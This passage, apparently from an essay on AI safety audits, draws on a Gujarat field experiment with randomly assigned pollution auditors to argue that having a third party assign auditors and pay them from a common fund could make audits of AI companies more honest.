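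INPO avoids the difficulty by choosing the inspectors itself. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, suggests how much this could matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) covers 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

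Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether a model is safe, so the same changes might achieve less in AI. But they would be cheap, and they would not require agreement on what a safe model is. Illinois could adopt them before its audits begin in 2028. The six companies that signed the accord could do so sooner by paying into a common fund and having a third party assign the auditors.
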